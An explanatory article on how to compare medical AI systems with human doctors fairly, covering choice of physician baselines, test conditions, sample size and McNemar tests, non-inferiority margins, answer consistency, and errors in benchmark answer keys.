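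The best doctor scored 41%. If all 21 doctors had been equally good, with a 20% chance of getting each of the 36 cases right, the luckiest would typically have scored about 33%. So the best doctor was probably better than the rest, though perhaps by less than the 41% score suggests. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 49.3% without the simulated panel.

MAI-DxO's published scores cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' scores cover only 56. This mismatch probably did not inflate MAI-DxO's lead, because the AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 cases than on the full set.

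The choice of doctors matters more. A GP who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, and nobody expects the GP to finish the diagnosis alone. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master such a range of cases, and they ask whether the right comparison is with an individual doctor or a hospital team.

A team of similar generalists would probably still have lost. If five of them erred independently and always recognised a right answer when one of them suggested it, they would reach 1 − 0.801⁵, or about 67%. It would take nine to pass 85.5%. Both assumptions favour the doctors, since some cases would be too hard for all of them. A team that included the relevant specialists might do much better, but Microsoft did not test one.

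The 2026 paper added a second set of more ordinary cases, as well as doctors who could look things up. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new scores, shown here beside those from the preprint.

| Test | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, hard cases, doctors without references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| 2026, hard cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
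| 2026, hard cases, doctors with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 2026, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

Most of the difference in doctors' scores between the two papers comes from access to references, which added 14 points, rather than from Microsoft recruiting better doctors. Doctors without references did about equally well in both papers, so changes in the group or the marking can account for only a little of the difference. Some doctors may have found the published cases themselves while searching, but if many had, they would surely have scored well above 36%. Both papers still compared the AI with individual generalists.

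The emergency cases changed the task as well. MAI-DxO scored 80% on them, down from 83% on the hard cases. The doctors scored 47%, compared with 36% for the doctors with references on the hard cases and 22% for those without. The emergency cases are closer to what generalists normally see, so this is the most useful of the four comparisons for a hospital. MAI-DxO's lead shrank as the test became fairer to the doctors, but it was still large, at 33 points.

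None of this shows how MAI-DxO compares with the best doctors, because neither paper tested them on these cases. Microsoft AI titled its announcement of the new results *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and "superintelligence" usually means ability beyond that of the best human experts. The 304 hard cases also included no healthy patients, so they can't be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones.

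### Two internists and 76 emergency patients

The real patients in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) came from the same Boston hospital. The paper reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1. It first appeared as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the title no longer included "superhuman" when *Science* published the final version in April 2026.

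Five experiments used written cases, and most of the doctors' scores came from earlier studies. On diagnostic reasoning, for example, o1 scored 97%, compared with 74% for doctors in a 2024 trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues. On management reasoning, which covers decisions about tests and treatment, o1 scored 89% and the doctors 34%. Reusing old scores let Brodeur's team compare o1 with more than 100 doctors without recruiting them all again. But different people may have graded the old and new answers, and o1 would benefit if its graders were slightly more generous. That is unlikely to explain the 55-point gap on management reasoning, but it could account for part of a smaller gap.

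The sixth experiment used records from 76 emergency patients (79 in the preprint). o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) specialising in internal medicine suggested diagnoses from the same records. With the information available at triage, when staff first assess a patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the two doctors. o1's lead over the better doctor was nine patients, small enough that chance could have affected the result.

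Arjun Manrai, one of the senior researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model had beaten "our very large physician baseline". That is a fair description of the baseline for the written cases, but the baseline for the real patients was two people.

Whether the two internists were a suitable comparison depends on the claim. Internists take over many of the patients whom the emergency department admits, so they are a reasonable comparison for a second opinion on diagnosis. But they don't normally work at triage, and emergency doctors might have done better or worse on the same records. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that AI outperforms emergency doctors.

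Outside experts raised related objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the press release too optimistic for saying that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", since it had only offered second opinions on written records. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield asked which patients the model got wrong, because its errors might be concentrated among older people or those who speak little English. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a rival project to build medical AI, praised the blinded comparisons and the number of physician baselines, but objected that the model saw no images and that the cases had been curated for teaching.

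Brodeur's team has a good answer to the complaint about teaching cases, at least for the sixth experiment. Adam Rodman, another senior researcher, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The team also looked for signs that o1 had seen published cases during training, and found no significant difference between its scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff. They had already agreed in the preprint with their critics' broader point that diagnosis is only part of emergency care. These replies don't show how emergency doctors would have scored.

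If a hospital wants the model for second opinions, the natural comparison is with a second doctor. If errors at triage were independent, which is unrealistic, at least one of the two attendings would have the right diagnosis for about 78% of patients, and at least one of o1 and the better attending would have it for about 85%. Adding o1 instead of another doctor would then gain about 7 percentage points, but only if somebody could choose correctly when the two opinions differed. Shared errors could make the gain larger or smaller, so the hospital would need to see the results for each patient.

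The choice of specialty is harder to defend in a 2026 *Nature* study by Ferber and colleagues. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, they built a simulated emergency department from 574 patient records covering eight diagnoses. An AI system based on GPT-4o and o1-preview could question simulated patients and request procedures. Ten doctors worked through 311 of the cases. The AI system was right in 87.8% of cases and the doctors in 78.1%. The AI system also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, while the doctors requested 38.3%.

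Those doctors' listed specialties were internal medicine, radiology, and haemato-oncology (blood diseases and cancer), not emergency medicine. The records again came from Boston, while Ferber's group is based in Germany, so the doctors were probably used to a different health system. These differences weaken the result on procedures in particular, because what doctors order depends partly on local habits, and radiologists usually carry out scans that other doctors have requested. The diagnostic result is less vulnerable, but using emergency doctors might have reduced or removed the AI system's 10-point lead. Separate scores for each specialty would at least show whether the internists came closer to the AI system than the radiologists did.

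### Doctors who use the AI system

Many hospitals are more interested in giving doctors a new tool than in replacing them. The relevant comparison for these hospitals is between doctors with the AI system and similar doctors without it. Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials of this kind with GPT-4. One tested diagnosis with 50 doctors and six written cases, and the other tested management with 92 doctors and five cases. McDuff and colleagues at Google had 20 internists diagnose 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and counted an answer as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere in a list of ten.

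| Study | Doctors without the AI system | Doctors with it | AI system alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff, diagnosis (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh, management (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between unaided doctors and the AI system closed when doctors could use the system. In Goh's diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than unaided doctors, but doctors who could use it scored only 2 points higher. GPT-4 helped doctors much more with patient management, even though its own lead there was smaller, so a model's lead over doctors is a poor guide to how much it will help them.

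A model newer than GPT-4 might help more because it gives better advice, but the diagnosis trial suggests that good advice is not enough. A more accurate model doesn't help a patient whose doctor rejects a correct suggestion.

Xing sees the opposite danger in the management results, where doctors using GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same as GPT-4 alone. He thinks they may have deferred to it without realising. The averages could also match if doctors corrected some of the model's mistakes but rejected some of its good advice. Doctors in the diagnosis trial did not defer very often, or they would have scored close to 92%. Researchers could test Xing's explanation by counting how often doctors followed the model when it was wrong.

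In the table, GPT-4 scored 92% alone and 76% with a doctor. The trial used finished case summaries, so it supports having GPT-4 diagnose without a doctor only when such a summary is available.

### Working back from the decision

A tester can usually work out which people to compare the AI with from the decision the result is meant to inform. The hypothetical hospital, for example, might be deciding whether its model should check lung scans for clots at night.

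1. **Write down what will happen if the answer is no.** At this hospital, a radiology trainee will go on reading the scans at night.
2. **Find out how that person really works.** If the trainee can consult reference books and telephone a senior radiologist, the baseline is a trainee with books and a telephone. Taking them away would make the model look better than it is.
3. **Test the AI system in the role it will have.** If the trainee will see the model's answer before deciding, the hospital should compare trainees who see it with trainees who don't. The model's score alone is relevant only if it will act alone.
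4. **Combine people's answers as the workplace does.** When one trainee reads each scan, the baseline is the average trainee. If two doctors read it and a third settles disagreements, the test should follow the same rule. A best-of-three score is suitable only where somebody can reliably identify the best answer.
5. **Choose the group, the statistic and the necessary margin before seeing any results.** Otherwise the hospital can find a weak enough doctor for almost any model to beat.

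Different decisions about the same model need different comparisons. If the hospital wanted to stop sending difficult scans to a specialist centre, the model should be compared with the centre's radiologists. For patients who would otherwise see no doctor, the right comparison may be no care. A company claiming that its model exceeds all human ability should identify the best experts on one set of cases and test them on another, because the top scorers on the first set may have been lucky.

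The present arrangement can also set a low standard. If the night trainees miss many clots, a model could beat them and still be unsafe. The hospital should then add a second baseline of good performance, such as its senior radiologists' score. This would help it judge whether it could do better by changing its rota, while still using the trainees' score to check whether the model improves on current practice.

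Claims about the results should include the same details. "AI is four times better than doctors" leaves out the cases, the type of doctor and the conditions they worked under. A fuller summary of Microsoft's later result would say that on 304 difficult published cases, MAI-DxO gave the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, while generalists working alone with textbooks and online references did so 36% of the time. When a study has several human baselines, the headline figure should come from the one closest to normal practice. For MAI-DxO, that rules out the comparison with doctors who could not look anything up, even though it gives the system its largest lead.

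## Test conditions and sample size

The same doctors can score well on one test and badly on another with the same cases, because scores depend on what the doctors see, what they may look up and how long they have. Even under good conditions, a test with few doctors or few cases can give a misleading result by chance.

### How conditions change the human score

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the papers that introduced 101 visual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions about pictures). Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those did not say how many people took part. Just one stated a time limit. Nobody can repeat the tests without these details, though, as Kang's group points out, the gaps don't prove that the original tests were careless.

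The group then ran its own baseline with 960 questions from ten benchmarks, cutting each question down to two possible answers. The 100 online participants saw some pictures for 80 milliseconds, too short a time to move their eyes, and others for as long as they liked. They read the question before or after seeing the picture.

| | Question after the picture | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
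| Picture shown for as long as the viewer wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people in the hardest condition and only 6 beat them in the easiest. The developer of any of the seven models that won only in the hardest condition could have reported either a win or a loss against humans by choosing the test condition, a detail that most papers leave out.

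Even the easiest condition may have lowered people's scores. Published human accuracy on V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, is 98.95%, but Kang's participants reached only 60.6%. They could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, setting no time limit, and either allowing people to zoom or stating that the display limited their score. They also recommend giving people and models the same answer options, since restoring the original two to five options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points.

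Access to reference material can matter even more. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested primary care doctors and AMIE, Google's medical conversation system, on multiple-choice questions about medicines. On the easier questions, doctors scored 46.6% from memory and 67.4% with the official drug information in front of them. AMIE scored 52.8% without this information and 73.8% with it. With equal access, AMIE led by about 6 points, which was not statistically significant. AMIE would lead by about 27 points if only it had the drug information, and trail by about 15 if only the doctors had it.

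The amount of information in a case can also favour one side. In Brodeur's emergency study, o1's lead over the doctors was greatest at triage, "where there is the least information available", according to the researchers, quoted on the medical reference site epocrates. The written record is thin at that stage, but a doctor could normally look at the patient. The test may therefore have withheld the most information from the doctors at the stage where o1 did best.

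Pay can affect how hard people try. A flat fee per case rewards a doctor for finishing quickly, while a bonus for correct answers rewards checking. Practice also improves performance, especially when the test uses unfamiliar software.

Reports often omit the test conditions on the AI side as well. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the reports lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score.

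### Equal conditions and normal conditions

A tester who gives both sides the same material and rules can be more confident that any difference in scores comes from the participants. But the conditions the tester chooses usually resemble one side's ordinary work more than the other's, as the written records in the clot test did.

The alternative is to let each side work as it normally would. The doctor sees the patient, opens the health record and calls a colleague, while the AI system uses whatever inputs and software it would have in the hospital. This gives a better idea of how the two would compare in practice, but makes it harder to tell why one did better. If the doctor finds more clots, it might be because they reasoned better or just because they saw the patient's swollen leg.

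RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) names internal and external validity as aims. A test has internal validity if it supports its conclusion about cause, and external validity if that conclusion holds outside the test. Equal conditions mainly help with internal validity, which a researcher studying diagnostic reasoning needs. Normal conditions mainly help with external validity, which is mostly what a hospital needs when choosing between a model and its present service.

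Normal working conditions do not always favour people. A radiology trainee at four in the morning is tired and gets interrupted, so a test on a quiet afternoon would overstate how well that trainee performs at work. The AI system can also do worse in practice, for example if it cannot read the hospital's older scanned letters.

### Google's AMIE studies

Google has tested AMIE and doctors mainly under the same conditions, but those conditions suit a chatbot. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 159 scenarios, with actors in Canada and India playing the patients. The actors played each scenario twice by live text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order. Neither the actors nor the specialists who graded the consultations knew which ones were with AMIE. AMIE's 12-point lead on first-choice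 diagnoses came from this study. The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors did so on 25 of 26.

Doctors send patients typed messages, usually about a prescription or a test result, but they rarely conduct a whole consultation by live chat. The doctors in the study had two practice sessions, while AMIE had trained on a large number of simulated consultations. There was also a time limit, which probably hindered the doctors more than AMIE because they had to type their replies.

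Tu and colleagues checked whether the chat format had hurt the doctors by limiting the information they gathered. They gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked it for diagnoses. AMIE did about as well from these as from its own conversations, which is good evidence that its lead did not come from doctors gathering too little information. The doctors had apparently asked good enough questions but drawn weaker conclusions from the answers.

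The check has two limits. A program graded the diagnoses here, and AMIE's lead over the doctors was significant only when the top four or more diagnoses were counted. The doctors listed about five on average and sometimes only three, while AMIE listed ten, so some of that lead may reflect longer lists. When specialists did the grading, AMIE's lead was significant even for the first diagnosis, where list length makes no difference. The transcripts also contain only what people typed, so neither AMIE nor the doctors could see, for example, that a patient was struggling to breathe.

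Text chat could explain much more of the difference in ratings for empathy and communication. The doctors couldn't use their voices or facial expressions, and AMIE wrote much longer replies. Tu's group acknowledges that this may have been unfair to the doctors.

The 2026 study by Liévin and colleagues extended the test to treatment. Twenty-one doctors and a newer version of AMIE each handled 100 scenarios, with three text-chat visits per scenario. Both sides could consult the same 627 clinical guidelines. The doctors could take notes, reread earlier conversations and study the guidelines for as long as they liked after each visit. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits and the doctors' in 72%. The figures for third visits were 98% and 81%.

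The doctors had the same access to the guidelines as AMIE but could not use them as fully. AMIE loaded about six full documents at a time, drafted four plans and merged them into one. AMIE normally works this way, so the test was fair to allow it, but no doctor could do the same between patients. The guidelines were also British, while the doctors practised in Canada and India. The doctors found suitable documents about as often as AMIE did, but the British advice may have been harder for them to apply. At the second visit, 75% of their treatments matched the guidelines, compared with 93% of AMIE's.

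The largest gap was in the precision of treatment recommendations, which was 96% for AMIE and 62% for the doctors on the first visit. This result probably depends heavily on the format, because the doctors typed their orders as free text. In hospitals, ordering software often fills in standard doses, and a pharmacist may query an incomplete prescription.

Some of the doctors may not have performed as they would at work. Google's published peer-review file, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), includes comments from a physician referee who read the two sample scenarios. In one, about rheumatoid arthritis, the doctor reached a conclusion immediately without asking further questions, and other physicians who saw the example shared the referee's concern. The doctor in the second scenario behaved much more normally. Two scenarios are too few to establish whether the baseline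 was weak, but outsiders have little other evidence because Google released the doctors' conversations for only those two, while it released AMIE's output for every scenario.

Google also tested AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), where AMIE interviewed people with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. It again used text chat, and it could not see the patients' health records. Its diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. AMIE no longer had the large lead it had in the simulations, as one would expect if the chat format had been holding doctors back. But the patients were also different, so the clinic result can't show how much of the earlier lead came from the format.

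### What 76 patients can show

At triage in Brodeur's study, o1 was right for 51 of 76 patients (67.1%) and the better of the two doctors was right for 42 (55.3%), a difference of 11.8 percentage points. Another 76 patients would have given a somewhat different result, and a 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

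A simple calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate groups of patients. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the luck, is

√(0.671 × 0.329 / 76 + 0.553 × 0.447 / 76) = 0.078, or 7.8 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 15 points either way. The interval runs from roughly −4 to 27, so o1 could be slightly worse than this doctor or much better.

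But o1 and the doctor assessed the same patients, so a paired analysis is possible. Patients whom both got right or both got wrong don't help to distinguish them, so the analysis compares the number whom only o1 diagnosed correctly with the number whom only the doctor did. The scores are enough to calculate the difference between these two counts, which is nine patients, but not the counts themselves.

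| Only o1 right | Only the doctor right | 95% interval for o1's lead, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 5 to 19 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 4 | 2 to 22 | 0.049 |
| 17 | 8 | −1 to 24 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 14 | −4 to 27 | 0.19 |

The p-value, from McNemar's test, is the chance of a split at least this uneven if o1 and the doctor were equally good, so that each disagreement was like a fair coin toss. The last row is close to what we would expect if their errors were unrelated, and it matches the simple calculation. Real errors usually overlap because some patients are hard for everyone, so the true interval is probably narrower than plus or minus 15 points. At the usual threshold of 0.05, o1's lead is significant only if there were at most 17 patients on whom just one of the two was right. Any paper that compares an AI system and a doctor on the same cases should report how many cases only the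 AI got right and how many only the doctor got right.

Brodeur and colleagues tested each patient's record at triage, at the first assessment by a doctor, and at admission. This shows how accuracy changes as information arrives, but the sample is still 76 patients rather than 228, because a misleading history may cause the same doctor to err at all three stages.

Readers can use McNemar's test to catch mistakes in published results. Liévin's group reports that 100% of AMIE's follow-up recommendations were appropriate at the second visit, compared with 97% of the doctors', with a p-value below 0.001. With 100 scenarios, the two sides therefore differed on three, all in AMIE's favour. The test treats those three as coin tosses, which would all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the p-value should be 0.25. One of the referees queried a nearly identical figure in the draft. The main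 results do not depend on this number, and AMIE's 23-point lead in appropriate plans is far too large to come from luck in the choice of scenarios.

### Many doctors reading many cases

The calculations so far compare o1 with one particular doctor, and adding more patients would not show how it compares with doctors in general. The second doctor in Brodeur's study was right for 50% of the patients. If these two doctors were a random sample of attending physicians and nothing else were known, the 95% interval for the average physician's score would be 52.6% plus or minus 33 points. An average as low as 20% or as high as 85% is implausible, but two scores contain almost no information about how much doctors vary, so any narrower range has to come from other studies or from assumptions.

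Suppose the true accuracy of individual doctors typically differs from the average by 8 points, and each is right about 55% of the time. If luck with the cases were independent for each doctor, the squared standard error of the group's average score, in percentage points, would be about

8² / doctors + 2,475 / (doctors × cases).

Only the second term shrinks when the researchers add cases.

| Doctors | Cases each | Total readings | 95% margin |
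|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 152 | ±14 points |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | ±11 points |
| 20 | 76 | 1,520 | ±4 points |

Recruiting 18 more doctors reduces the uncertainty far more than finding 924 more patients, and it takes fewer readings. (These margins are too small if some cases are hard for everyone, but that difficulty affects the AI system too and partly cancels out when both sides read the same cases.)

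Radiologists have a standard design for this problem, the multi-reader, multi-case study. To test an AI tool for finding clots, a researcher might ask 15 radiologists to read the same 200 scans twice, once with the tool and once without. Half would use the tool in the first session and the other half in the second. A gap of about four weeks between sessions would help them forget the scans. The researcher would calculate how much each radiologist improved with the tool, then use a statistical model that treats the radiologists and the scans as samples from larger groups. The model's confidence interval estimates the average improvement for similar radiologists reading similar scans. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on computer-assisted detection recommends this kind of study.

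A comparison with human experts needs enough experts and enough cases. Goh's trial of GPT-4 for diagnosis had 50 doctors but only six cases, so a different six might have changed the result. The AMIE studies had plenty of scenarios and a fair number of doctors, but each scenario went to only one doctor. If a doctor did badly, it is hard to tell whether the doctor was weak or the scenarios were difficult. Each doctor in Liévin's study also handled about five scenarios, and one weak doctor could fail all five. Treating the 100 scenarios as unrelated therefore makes the intervals somewhat too narrow, though not by enough to cast doubt on AMIE's 23-point lead.

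### How much worse is acceptable

A hospital may accept an AI system that is no better than its doctors if the system is faster or available at night. It then needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the system could be worse than the doctors by more than a stated margin. The system passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in performance (system minus doctors) lies above the negative of that margin.

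Failing to find a significant difference is much weaker evidence. At the third visit in Liévin's study, AMIE avoided inappropriate investigations in 88% of scenarios and the doctors in 90%, a difference that was not significant. A rough unpaired interval for the difference runs from AMIE being 11 points worse to 7 points better. The paper calls AMIE's plans "non-inferior" overall, but its statistical methods set no non-inferiority margin and describe only tests for a difference. "Non-inferior" is justified where AMIE was clearly better, as on the overall quality of its plans. On inappropriate investigations, whether AMIE is non-inferior depends on how much worse a hospital would accept.

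The margin is a judgement about harm, so researchers should choose it with clinicians, and preferably patients. If the hospital's present service finds 85% of clots, a margin of 5 percentage points would allow up to 50 extra missed clots per 1,000 patients who have one. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the patients whose clots are missed and what the hospital gains in return.

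The FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials concerns drugs, but its reasoning about margins also applies to the clot service. Researchers first estimate how much better the existing treatment is than no treatment. The margin must be smaller than that benefit, and often they allow the new drug to lose no more than half of it. If a second reading by a senior radiologist had raised detection from 80% to 85%, a margin of 5 points would let the hospital replace both readers with a system that lost the whole improvement. Allowing the system to lose no more than half the improvement gives a margin of 2.5 points. Regulators generally expect researchers to fix the margin in advance and justify it on both clinical and statistical grounds, and there is no standard figure for diagnostic AI.

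Small margins require large studies. Suppose the AI system and the present service are equally good and give different answers for 15% of patients with a clot. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of such patients needed is about

7.84 × 0.15 / margin².

Showing non-inferiority takes roughly 120 patients with clots for a margin of 10 points, 470 for 5 points and 1,900 for 2.5 points. If one scanned patient in five has a clot, finding 1,900 takes more than 9,000 scans. The hypothetical hospital test, with 20 clots, could not support a claim of non-inferiority at any margin a careful doctor would accept.

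### Right once and right every time

All of these comparisons use average accuracy, which can hide unreliable answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five most consistent models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but on average they got all four variants right on all four tries in 86% of the groups.

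A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all sixteen answers right in only 61% of groups. The real models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

If a model's errors vary from run to run, a hospital can remove many of them by running it several times and taking the majority answer. If the model misses the same kind of clot every time, repetition won't help, though staff may be able to learn which scans they need to check themselves. Average accuracy is still the right measure of how many patients will get a wrong answer when the model is run once per patient.

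People did not have to meet the same standard of consistency as the models. Four people answered one question from each group, once each, and 90.8% of their answers were right, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try. Human accuracy was 80.3% before Kelly and colleagues removed every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved. The models faced the opposite selection, since at least one model had to fail each question while the researchers were writing the test.

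The people and the AI worked under the same conditions, which probably lowered the people's scores. Nobody could use a calculator, copy and paste text, or count letters with software. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, which most adults at work would use a computer to do, three of the four people left one out or added one.

No one knows how people would do on the stricter test. If each person were right 90.8% of the time and made errors at random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Human errors probably cluster too, which would raise that figure. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 questions (63%), but this measures how often different people agree on the right answer, not how consistent one person is. The results show that the models are less reliable than their averages suggest, but they don't establish whether the models are less reliable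 than people.

Testing doctors for consistency is harder than testing a model because doctors remember cases. A hospital could change the name, age and wording in each record and show the versions to the same doctor several weeks apart, mixed in with other patients. The model would read the same versions, and the doctor and the model would each get credit for a patient only if they answered correctly on every version.

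## Errors in the answer key and how to re-check them fairly

The comparisons so far all depend on an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. Where the key is wrong, a doctor or model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, while one that makes the same mistake as the key gets a point. Correcting the key after re-checking only the doctors' answers, or only the model's, can distort a comparison more than the original mistakes did.

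### How answer keys are made

The most trusted medical answer keys use evidence that the test-takers haven't seen, either a pathologist's examination of biopsy tissue or a record of what later happened to the patient. But doctors rarely biopsy a mole that looks harmless, so the answers for those cases usually depend on opinion. Follow-up can miss a small clot that dissolves by itself, and researchers lose track of patients who move away.

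A reference standard can also combine several methods. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives the example of a stomach infection that laboratories diagnose from a culture, a tissue examination and a chemical test. The three can disagree, so the rule for combining them is part of the standard. If no accepted standard exists, a panel of experts may be able to write one. The FDA wants the panel to write it independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen, because experts who have seen the results could choose criteria that favor the new test.

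Many questions have no measurable answer, so the key records what one or more experts thought. Whether a patient with chest pain can safely go home tonight, for example, is a matter of judgement. A key written by one expert contains all of that expert's mistakes. A panel's majority vote removes many individual mistakes, but not the ones that most of its members share.

When experts disagree, the test's makers can take a vote, ask a senior colleague to decide, or let the experts talk until they agree. A vote overrules a minority that may be right, and in a discussion the most confident person may persuade the others. The makers can also accept more than one answer or drop the question. Dropping disputed questions removes doubtful answers from the key, but it also makes the test easier, because disputed questions are often the cases that doctors find hard.

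If the only available key is another fallible opinion, the FDA recommends reporting "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. An AI system that matches one radiologist on 94% of scans has 94% agreement. Both may be wrong on some of the scans where they match, and the radiologist may be wrong on some where they differ.

### How wrong keys change a score

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* a test-taker's accuracy on the sound questions, and *b* the chance that the test-taker gives the same wrong answer as a wrong key. Then

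observed score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*.

Suppose one in ten answers in the key is wrong. A model gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and matches the key on 2% of the rest, while a physician gets 85% right and matches the key on 5% of the rest.

| | Sound questions | Wrong keys | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 85.7% |
| Physician | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 77.0% |

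The model's lead shrinks from 10 points to 8.7. Most of the loss occurs because only nine-tenths of the questions have correct keys, and the other 0.3 points are lost because the physician matches more of the wrong keys than the model does. Somebody who answered every question correctly would score 90% on this test. A model that scored higher must have matched some wrong keys, perhaps because the published answers were in its training data.

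Wrong keys can also reverse a result if one side matches them much more often than the other. That could happen when a model similar to the one being tested wrote the key, or when the physicians in the baseline learned the same outdated rule as the physician who wrote the key. Suppose 27% of the keys are wrong. A physician is right on 90% of the questions with correct keys and matches 5% of the wrong keys, while a model is right on 80% and matches half of the wrong keys. The physician scores 67% and the model 72%.

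Such reversals require a key with many errors. If 27% of the key's answers are wrong, a 10-point lead disappears once the weaker side matches those wrong answers 27 percentage points more often than the stronger side. If 10% are wrong, the difference would have to be 90 points. Unless the two sides are close, a moderately faulty key will therefore usually identify the correct winner but misstate the margin.

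### Three audits of medical keys

Physicians' time is expensive, so test makers increasingly have software write the answer key. Three audits of such keys found very different error rates.

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a standard medical score, such as the risk of bleeding. Its developers made the answer key by having GPT-3.5 match notes to scores and GPT-4 extract the relevant facts, then using scripts to do the arithmetic. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited all 1,047 test questions with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first showed it each answer and how the developers had derived it, repeating this five times. In 279 cases (26.6%), Gemini flagged a problem in at least four of the five runs.

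They then had the model calculate every score from the notes alone, again five times. The runs agreed well enough to give a new answer for 887 questions. For 286 of these, or 27.3% of the whole test, the new answer either differed from the key by more than 5% or was that the score could not be calculated from the notes. Some mistakes were simple. GPT-4 had apparently taken a haemoglobin value for albumin, a different blood protein, and one script counted the same item twice when scoring a coma scale. One question asked for a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, although this patient's was low.

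Finally, three physicians who co-wrote the study answered 50 of the most disputed questions without seeing the earlier answers. Their answers matched the original key on 10 questions and the new answers on 37. Because these were the worst cases, the 20% match with the original key doesn't estimate its overall accuracy. The sample is more useful for checking the flags. If the original key were right on a fifth of all 286 flagged questions, the share of faulty answers in the key would fall from 27% to about 22%, before counting any errors among the 160 questions on which the runs' answers did not agree. Only one physician answered each question, so the audit doesn't measure how often two physicians would have agreed.

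The faulty key made current models look much worse. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original key, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new one. Part of that rise may come from errors they share with another AI model, which wrote most of the new key. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for matching the original key and the other for matching the new one. On the physicians' 50 questions, the copy trained on the original key averaged 38.4% late in training, and the copy trained on the new key averaged 51.9%. Training on a faulty key can apparently teach a model the key's mistakes, which would raise *b* in the formula.

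Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, found an even worse answer key in a test he had designed himself. The test asks 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients, such as whether a disease is still present. Software generated the reference answers, and physicians had corrected 54 of them. Stinard, an emergency physician, rechecked 120 of the questions. He rated each reference answer twice, alongside the answers of two AI systems, and one repeat brought the total to 241 ratings. He judged the reference answer fully correct in 44% of the ratings and outright wrong in 29.5%. A common mistake was reading "history of heart failure" to mean that the heart failure had gone away, when doctors normally mean that it is chronic.

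His sample overrepresented some question types. Weighting each type by its share of the 400 questions raises the share of defective reference answers from 44% to about 46%, so the uneven sample made little difference, though the largest type accounts for only 10 of the ratings. Two outside physicians were stricter and found 61% to 64% of the reference answers they reviewed defective.

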